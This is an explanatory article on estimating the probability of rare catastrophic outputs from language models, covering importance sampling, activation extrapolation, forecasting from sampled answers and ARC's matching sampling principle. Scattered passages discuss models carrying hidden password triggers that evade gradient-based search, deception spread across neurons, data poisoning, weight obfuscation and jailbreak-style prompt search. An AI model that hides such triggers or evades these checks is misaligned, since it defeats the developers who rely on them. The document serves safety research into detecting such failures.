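$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

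where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Each success counts for less the more the new distribution favoured it.

Suppose an input consists of two words, each drawn uniformly from a list of 1,000, and the model outputs the target only for "fire fire". The true probability is one in a million. Let the new distribution choose "fire" half the time in each position and spread the other half over the remaining 999 words. A quarter of the draws now succeed, and each success has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 draws there should be about 250 successes, which gives an estimate of 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The typical error is about 5%, and plain sampling would need some 330 million draws to match it.

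Now suppose that "ash ash" also triggers the target, so the true probability is two in a million. The new distribution produces "ash ash" only a quarter as often as the original, so a thousand draws will almost certainly miss it and the estimate will stay near one in a million. The formula is still correct on average, but a single estimate is likely to be too low when the new distribution rarely produces some of the triggers.

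Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways, both using gradients. A gradient here is an estimate, computed backwards through the network, of how much the target's logit would rise if one input token changed.

Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but changes how likely each one is. It gives token *xᵢ* in position *i* a score *sᵢ*, the average gradient for putting that token there, and sets

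$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the scores tilt the distribution. With *T* = 1, if one token scores 2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4. Because the scores and the distribution depend on each other, the method starts with the original distribution, then draws 256 inputs and updates the scores in each of 256 rounds. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from these rounds.

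ITGIS can't represent a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as one whose logit is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead reweights whole inputs in proportion to exp(*Mₜ*(*x*)/*T*), where *Mₜ*(*x*) is the target's logit on input *x*. There are too many possible inputs to list all their probabilities, so MHIS takes a random walk among them. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits each input in proportion to its reweighted probability. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards.

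### Activation extrapolation

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model outputs the target. It can therefore estimate the target's probability even if none of the inputs produces the target.

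The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input and fits a bell curve to the shortfalls. If the average shortfall were 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target would have the highest logit only when the shortfall was at least five standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula and meant GLD only as a baseline.

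Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on *n* = 65,536 random inputs and record the final activations, 512 numbers per input, from which the model computes its logits.
2. Rescale these activations so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions. Then find the shortest push away from the average activation that would make the target win.
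3. Split each activation into a part *a* along that direction and a part *b* containing everything else. The two parts are uncorrelated over the sample.
4. Treat them as independent, combine every *a* with every *b*, and return the fraction of the *n*² combinations in which the target wins.

The gain comes from the last step, which pairs every sampled *a* with every sampled *b*. Suppose, to simplify, that the target wins only if *a* and *b* are each in their top thousandth. In 10,000 samples, about ten have a high enough *a* and ten a high enough *b*, but probably none has both. Pairing them gives 10 × 10 = 100 successes among 100 million pairs, or one in a million, which is right if the parts are independent. With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. QLD doesn't have to check each pair, because for each *b* the values of *a* that make the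 target win form a single interval, so it can sort the *a*s and quickly count how many fall inside.

QLD saves the most samples if the two parts contribute equally to the target. Wu and Hilton calculated that estimating an event of probability *p* would then take about *p*^(−1/2) samples, or 10,000 for *p* = 10⁻⁸. If *b* matters twice as much as *a*, it takes about *p*^(−5/9), or 28,000. If only *a* matters, QLD is no better than plain sampling and takes 100 million.

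### Which methods won

The table gives the Itakura–Saito loss of each method, averaged over the eight distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
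| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best scores correspond to large errors. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low. For the constant guess on the four-layer model, the equivalent errors are 36 times too high or 5 times too low.

The averages also hide large differences between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS did better than ITGIS on the ARCTHEORY template (0.55 against 2.30) but worse on Spanish tokens (2.19 against 1.66). QLD beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish tokens.

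Wu and Hilton think MHIS overtakes ITGIS on larger models because those models are harder to approximate by adding up the effects of single tokens. Giving QLD more samples improved its performance, but it levelled off and was still worse than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining gap to QLD's assumption that two parts of the activation are independent. The parts are uncorrelated, but evidently still depend on each other.

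The methods had equal budgets, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Importance sampling needs new runs for every target, while QLD reuses one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets. On the other hand, the sampling methods were fairly simple. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, and says the researchers left them out because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

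The correction formula is a bigger problem because fitting it requires the true probabilities of similar rare events, and a developer who had those would hardly need the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the benchmark without the correction. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. QLD didn't return zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

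Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones, for example a one-in-a-billion event into nine successive one-in-ten events. They fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the model's final activations and draw a population of simulated activations from it. They keep the ones closest to making the target the model's top output, copy and randomly perturb them, and repeat until the target is the top output. The probability estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat it under the Itakura–Saito loss, because that loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates.

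So the 2024 ranking depends partly on the correction and the loss function. The reference values are also imprecise at the bottom of the range. A one-in-a-billion token is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its reference value a typical error of 48%.

These results all concern a single token produced in response to scrambled text. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it, but the behaviour developers care about would involve long outputs or a series of actions. They suggest that a second language model could detect such behaviour, for example by judging whether a piece of code contains bugs.

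### Why importance sampling needs to find a trigger

If no input drawn from the tilted distribution triggers the target, every term in the importance sampling average is zero, and so is the estimate. ITGIS and MHIS look for triggers by following increases in the target's logit, which works if inputs that nearly trigger the behaviour raise the logit a little. But if a model misbehaves only on a 12-token password, and its logit for the bad output is as low with eleven correct tokens as with none, the random walk has no increase to follow and returns zero, as it would for a harmless model.

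Wu and Hilton give the SHA-256 hash function as their example. Importance sampling fails because finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Importance sampling is also a form of red-teaming. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so reducing its estimate would be a new way to train models.

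The Alignment Research Center illustrates the use of such an estimate with a detector that flags an action only if it is too large in 20 separate directions at once. Suppose the model has one feature for each direction that makes the action too large in that direction, and each feature is active 1% of the time. The presumption of independence then gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ that all 20 are active together, even if no one has ever observed this.

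QLD falls far short of this. It learns its distribution from the final activations on ordinary inputs, so it could miss a trigger that works through a mechanism those inputs never activate. Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) describes the activation extrapolation methods, including QLD, as based on simplified versions of deductive estimators, which follow the activations through the whole network.

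The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the probability of rare outputs by starting from a description of the input distribution and working out an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before. It is hard to choose what to keep, because an approximation that fits typical activations well may discard the features that matter for a catastrophe. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which would be nearly useless for describing ordinary behaviour, and ARC had no precise criterion that would preserve one. It also acknowledged in 2024 that its experiments had not beaten importance sampling. Wu and colleagues have since used related methods to estimate rare events in random networks without samples. Critics of the programme doubt that any method could detect a trigger hidden with enough care.

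### Forecasting from ordinary samples

Other researchers have tried to predict rare failures from a model's behaviour alone. Jones and colleagues note that deployed chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even a query that a model nearly always refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer. They call this the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close the model came to giving a harmful answer, which a pass-or-fail result does not.

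The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁸ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so *Q*(10,000) should be about 10⁻² and *Q*(100,000) about 10⁻¹. A deployment of 100,000 queries would then probably include one that gets the harmful answer about one time in ten. They convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), which turns the pattern into a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

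"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method on Anthropic's Claude models with queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The largest simulated deployments were 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution.

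Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in most of these experiments, because the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to measure it with fewer. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes the model less likely to refuse, sample answers from this altered model, and reweight them by how likely the original model was to give them. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can measure probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

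Their results show that checking a single answer per query can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its top-ranked token. When 10,000 answers were sampled at random for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

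Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst case among unseen queries. But they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each request between the test and deployment sets, so most requests in one set had close variants in the other.

Two more 2026 methods estimate rare behaviours by steering sampling towards them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and periodically moves the sampling budget to the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general toolkit for such estimates. Dorman and colleagues describe the field as still at an early stage.

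According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the straight-line forecast assumes that the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment, which is false for several common distributions, including the bell curve. It also assumes that the test set contains the kinds of query that will score highest in use. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the forecast extrapolates from prompts that have nothing to do with the failure.

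The method did badly on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion weights, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In an example they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

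They argue that a better forecaster cannot fix this if a model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, so they change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the worst results in the simulated deployment. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so their main method allows only changes that lower risk scores.

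This training needs a large set of prompts that includes rare, dangerous ones. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum supplied the dangerous prompts themselves, as 0.32% of the prompts. A developer facing a deliberately hidden trigger wouldn't know which prompts to include.

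## The matching sampling principle

In the 2024 experiments on small language models, searching for bad inputs worked better than modelling the network's activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still expected reasoning about the internals to work better eventually. Hilton describes the next step as going back to basics, with networks simpler than any language model and algorithms whose accuracy ARC could hope to prove.

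ARC also stopped looking for the right axioms. Neither the six conditions that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022 nor those in their 2024 paper had led to a satisfactory estimator. Hilton recalls that it was always confusing why an explanation had to meet one particular formal condition. The reason is much clearer if the condition is that the explanation must be good enough for a certain task.

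In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out to find an estimator that uses a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an estimator always exists. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC previously had no standard for judging whether a method was good enough, but experiments and proofs can now show whether a method matches sampling.

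### Three independent conditions

ARC's motivating example is a catastrophe detector *C* that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that someone has worked out from the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

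Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. With the structural knowledge, about a million runs for each condition are enough, or three million in all. This gives only a rough estimate, because a one-in-a-million condition will typically occur about once in a million runs. Measuring the conditions to within 10% would take about 100 million runs each, while plain sampling would need 10²⁰ runs for the same precision. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* gives a version with three conditions of probability 10⁻¹⁰ and a catastrophe of probability 10⁻³⁰. It also notes that each sample takes more than one run of the model, since the output has to be judged, perhaps by a committee of other AI systems.

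The estimate relies on the conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden cause triggers all three at once on one input in a billion. The rate of each condition barely changes, so the three million runs would almost certainly look the same as before. But the probability of a catastrophe is now about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Only knowledge of the network's structure can rule out such a cause, and the explanation π has to supply that knowledge.

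ARC doesn't expect real networks to split into three neat conditions, or into anything else that people could easily follow. Hilton says that in the formal conjecture, π is a string of bits with no prescribed format. In the algorithms ARC has written, π might be something like a large table of weights broken into simpler components.

### The first statement

Let *M* be an architecture, meaning the design of a network without its weights, and let θ be the weights. *M*_θ is the network with those weights, followed by the catastrophe detector, so it turns an input *x* into a number. The input is a string of *n* random bits. Realistic inputs fit this format if the first part of *M*_θ is a generator that turns random bits into, for example, a picture of an animal.

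ARC's first attempt at the principle goes as follows. For every architecture *M* there is an estimator *G*, such that for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. *G*(θ, π, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of *M*_θ.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output:

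$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

3. *G* is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error both come from sampling. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of exactly ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, the estimator may take no longer than about 10,000 runs, and its error may be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

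The order of the clauses determines what each one can depend on. The estimator comes before the weights, so a single estimator has to work for every network of a given design, including networks whose weights an opponent chose. The explanation comes after the weights, so it can depend on them. The tolerance comes last, so the same explanation has to work for both quick estimates and very precise ones.

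ARC limits the length of π because it hopes to learn the explanation at the same time as the weights, and a much longer explanation would make each learning step much slower. It also believes that a network's structure never takes much more space to describe than the network itself, because anything else would be an outrageous coincidence.

### Closing a loophole

This first statement doesn't work, because π could contain the answer. The average output is a single number that fits easily within the length limit, so *G* could copy it from π and give an instant, exact estimate without anyone learning anything about the network.

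ARC's repair starts from the idea that an estimator with a real explanation should be able to answer many questions about a network. The network now takes two inputs, a context *c* and the old input *x*. For instance, *c* might be the opening of a conversation and *x* everything that follows. The estimator receives *c* and has to estimate the average output over *x* in that context. Because the explanation has to be ready before anyone draws *c*, it can't contain just the one answer that *G* will need. The accuracy requirement becomes

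$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The rest of the statement stays the same, and ARC calls the result its mainline version. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, and no explanation the size of the weights could list an answer for each. If *c* is only a few bits long, the explanation can still list every answer, so the principle is only interesting where there are far more contexts than the explanation could cover this way.

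The error is now an average over contexts, because ARC could not have demanded accuracy for every context. Suppose that *M*_θ treats *c* as a computer program and runs it on *x*. The worst possible *c* would be an arbitrarily strange program, and π could not help with it because π was written beforehand. So ARC asks only about contexts that nobody has picked to be difficult. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong in a small share of contexts.

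### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be nearly trivial without the third requirement, since sampling itself is fast enough and, on average, accurate enough. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means that the estimator deduces the average output from the structure of the computation. With sampling, one instead infers that the observed outputs have some unidentified reason behind them, and that the same reason applies to other inputs.

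ARC illustrates this with an estimator whose explanation contains only a simple argument that the average output should be 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should put it at

$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

For 100-bit inputs, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. As in the earlier example of the sum with 2²⁵⁶ terms, the estimator counts what it has computed and treats the rest as 0.

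Almost anyone would bet on 1. ARC doesn't dispute that, but believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why. An estimator given this explanation would return 1, and the principle requires only that some suitable explanation exists.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center reduces this to the rule that an estimator must never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not conclude that they are correlated, even if the samples come from a description of an earlier layer that it deduced properly. It also cannot get around the rule by building an elaborate object out of the network and sampling that.

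Under a strict reading of these rules, Quadratic Logit Decomposition from the 2024 experiments doesn't qualify, because it estimates the distribution of the final activations from 65,536 sampled inputs. The example with three conditions doesn't quite qualify either. It derives the conditions' independence from structure but gets their one-in-a-million probabilities by sampling, and a fully mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those too.

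ARC offers the absence of random or pseudorandom sampling as a rule of thumb, but warns that it isn't entirely correct. It fails, for example, when the task is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ(*i*) over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion. λ(*i*) is +1 if the whole number *i* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1.

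A sampler picks *m* of these numbers at random and averages their values of λ. A mechanistic estimator could start by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, which gives an estimate of 0. It could then compute λ for the same *m* numbers and add up the values, but divide by 2³⁰ instead of *m*. Each computed value replaces one presumed 0 in the total, and the other billion or so terms stay at 0. The numbers can be chosen at random because the estimator doesn't use them to infer the values of λ at the others.

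The choice of divisor greatly affects accuracy. Suppose that *m* is a million and the values add up to 2,000, which could easily happen by chance. The sampler's estimate is then 0.002, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.000002. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so the sampler's error is about 60 times larger than the mechanistic estimator's.

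The mechanistic estimate could have been badly wrong if λ had some hidden pattern. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the first presumption as proven and the second as unproven, but says the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. As HK01 reported, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of that hypothesis in 2026. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to *N* eventually grows barely faster than √*N*, about as a sum of coin flips would, which is the part of the presumption this estimate needs. ARC's position, which never depended on a proof, is that if the presumption had been false, there would have been an argument showing why, and the estimator could have used that argument as advice.

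*A Mike's-Eye View* also describes mechanistic methods more loosely, as ways to break a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Analysing a network one neuron at a time isn't enough, because deception would lie in how the neurons work together. The pieces have to be simple, and they have to look uncorrelated to a clever gambler with limited computing power. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms of this sort.

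The prohibition applies to the network but not to the source of its inputs. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC accepts that developers must learn this from data. ARC justifies the distinction on the grounds that training has selected the weights to look good to people, whereas nobody has optimised users' inputs, except in cases of data poisoning. Suppose that inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. An estimator can use samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the network's average output over that curve. ARC says this makes better use of the samples than running each one through the network.

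Hilton reports that few borderline cases remain and that people at ARC can usually agree on whether a method counts. They can't yet write the test down in a form an outsider could apply, and critics count this against the theory.

### Explaining a network while training it

Under the mainline version, a good explanation exists, but developers can't use it unless someone can find it. ARC therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain".

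It describes training as an algorithm *T* that turns a random seed *s* into weights. The seed stands for all the chance events in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. For every *T*, ARC conjectures, there is an explaining algorithm *E* that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that *T* takes. The error requirement is now an average over seeds as well as contexts:

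$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big]$$

Because *E* has the same seed, it can follow every step of training. The idea is that training builds structure into the weights through many small changes, and *E* adds to the explanation as each piece appears. If *E* takes as long as *T*, training costs the developer twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

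ARC has another reason to watch training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them afterwards would reveal nothing more than running the network, but an observer who had seen the structure form during training would still know about it.

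The mainline version is a special case in which *T* and *E* have unlimited computing power. *T* can then ignore its seed and search for the worst weights, while *E* searches for the most helpful explanation. With realistic limits on both, the guarantee still holds for every training algorithm, but only on average over its seeds. A developer who trains a large model once gets one seed, and the estimate for that model can be far off without violating the principle, as long as such errors are rare across seeds.

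The principle also has an average-case version, in which the weights are random rather than trained or selected. The weights are then the context *c*, and θ is empty. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that no π is needed because a random network has no structure to point out. The instances ARC has solved, including wide random networks, are of this type, and ARC regards them as the necessary foundation for any treatment of trained networks.

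| | Mainline | Train and explain | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | all | all | all |
| Weights | all, including the worst | average over seeds, for every training algorithm | average over random draws |
| Contexts | average | average | the random weights are the context |
| Tolerances | all | all | all |
| Explanation | exists | *E* builds it at a cost similar to training | not needed |

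All three versions still concern an average over inputs *x*, so none of them covers the worst input.

### Explanations that cannot be checked

A false explanation could mislead the estimator, so one might expect ARC to require that *G* can check π. It doesn't, for two reasons.

One reason is that the train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy. If *E*'s explanations reliably lead to good estimates, averaged over the randomness of training, the developer has what they need even if *G* cannot confirm each claim.

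The other reason is that some true and important facts about a network have no short proof. Suppose *T* tries random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. *E* has access to the search, so it can report that the average is high. But no structure produces the high average, so *G* has no short proof to verify and has to rely on *E*'s assertion. This complicates the idea that explanations describe structure and leave out chance. ARC's refined view is that π should leave out accidents but include odd features that the training process selected for.

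ARC extends the argument to the mainline version, which doesn't specify where π comes from. It imagines a network that behaves like a different set of coin flips for each setting of the weights. If the weights are 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, and the most lopsided will be about 37 standard deviations from an even split. If someone has picked the weights that produce that set, ARC thinks π may simply include that fact.

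A version with checkable explanations is possible, but ARC would have to multiply *G*'s time limit by the length of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, the estimator would need over a billion times as much computation as sampling, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to run it.

The matching sampling principle is less ambitious than the 2022 programme, in which Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that would stay close to the right answer even after an opponent added misleading arguments. The principle assumes a single explanation from a source that is trying to help. That seems reasonable if the developer runs *E*, but a mistake in *E* then carries over directly into the risk estimate.

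### From matching sampling to beating it

It isn't obvious that deduction can match sampling, since random samples are nearly always representative whatever the network. ARC argues that any difference sampling can detect must have a cause. In its example, a simple heuristic argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal this discrepancy, which is too large to be an accident if all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs matter.

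The cause might be that several gates share an input. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for random inputs. But *x*₂ appears in both, so the circuit needs only three bits to be 1, and the correct probability is 1/8. An explanation that identifies the shared input lets the estimator correct its figure without running the circuit.

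Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first 10 bits. There are 1,024 ways to set these, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for 49% of them. The explanation should then include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. It needn't include the 49%, because the estimator can compute that exactly by running all 1,024 cases, which takes about a tenth of the sampler's budget.

If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and assume the rest split evenly. Its typical error would be about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. This is only modestly better, which is why ARC conjectures only that deductive methods can match sampling. Once the explanation covers all the structure, what remains is effectively random, and we can learn about it only by computing it. If the budget is a sizeable fraction of the number of random cases, a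 deductive method has little advantage.

Trained networks have a lot of structure. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling even for the least favourable weights will do far better than sampling on these networks, at least when the required precision isn't extreme. The example with three conditions shows what such a gain could look like.

Matching sampling is not enough to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. If an event has probability *p*, the variance of its label is nearly *p*. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of *p*², which is within the allowed ε²*p* whenever *p* is at most ε². For an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸, the answer 0 therefore meets the accuracy requirement for any budget up to about 10¹⁸ runs. Within such a budget, a method that only matches sampling need not distinguish a model with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ from one that never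 fails. Applying the principle to rare catastrophes therefore depends on ARC's further argument that a method able to match sampling everywhere would have to exploit structure, and so would also work for rare events. That argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the conjecture, and a proof of the conjecture wouldn't establish it.

Some sampling methods, such as the importance sampling that performed best in 2024, work better than drawing inputs at random. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating these methods too. The principle comes close to implying this. One can treat the sampling program as an architecture, with its random choices as the input *x*. Under the principle, a mechanistic estimator can then match a single run of that program with the same compute. The argument has a gap, because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture,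 and here one estimator would have to work for a whole family of them.

Wu and colleagues state the principle in its broad form, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history of the weights, or to whatever process selected them. They call this claim bold. As an example, they say it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. Nobody has done anything like this. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that ARC had not demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers, since an estimator would have to find and use all the structure that training had created. ARC therefore began with random networks, which have no such structure.

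## Estimates without sampling in random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues published a method that estimates a random network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, it needs less computation than sampling. The method is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 but judged inadequate as a general estimator.

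### Cumulant propagation

The networks are multilayer perceptrons with *n* inputs, *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each, and *n* outputs. Each neuron applies an activation function φ to the weighted sum of its inputs. In most experiments φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). The network's inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, a common starting point for training.

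Cumulants split the average of a product into contributions from smaller groups of quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa[X]\kappa[Y]\kappa[Z] + \kappa[X,Y]\kappa[Z] + \kappa[X,Z]\kappa[Y] + \kappa[Y,Z]\kappa[X] + \kappa[X,Y,Z]$$

A first-order cumulant κ[*X*] is a mean, and a second-order cumulant κ[*X*, *Y*] is a covariance. The third-order cumulant κ[*X*, *Y*, *Z*] is what remains of the average of the product *XYZ* after subtracting the terms that come from means and covariances. Setting κ[*X*, *Y*] to zero gives the presumption of independence. For jointly Gaussian variables, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero.

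The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order *K*:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. Push the cumulants through the weight matrix *W*. This step is exact, because a weighted sum of quantities has cumulants that are weighted sums of theirs. The list of means μ becomes *W*μ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. Higher orders work the same way, with one copy of *W* for each index.
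3. Approximate the effect of the activation function on the cumulants, using a Hermite expansion (explained below).
4. Drop the cumulants above order *K* and the terms too small to matter.
5. Repeat for every layer, and return the means at the output.

Means and variances aren't enough because neurons in the same layer can be correlated. Suppose two hidden neurons both output ReLU(*x*), where *x* is a standard normal input. Each output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so if a neuron in the next layer adds them, the sum has mean 0.80. Treating the outputs as independent would give the sum a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. But the outputs are identical, so their covariance is also 0.34, and the correct variance is 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.34 = 1.36.

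The mistake affects averages one layer later. Suppose the next neuron subtracts one output from the other and applies a ReLU. The difference is always 0, so the average output is 0. An estimator that assumes independence gives the difference a variance of 0.68 and gives an average output of 0.33. An estimator that includes the covariance gets a variance of 0 and the correct average.

Covariances aren't always enough either. The sum of the two outputs is never negative, so applying another ReLU to it leaves the average at 0.80. But a normal distribution with the same mean and variance (1.36) has a quarter of its probability below zero, so an estimator that assumed this distribution would give 0.97. The true distribution is skewed, with a third cumulant of 2.61. Correcting for the skew lowers the estimate to 0.90, and higher-order cumulants would supply further corrections.

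Two identical neurons are an unusually bad case. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated contributions, so its total is close to Gaussian and the corrections are small.

### Approximating the activation function

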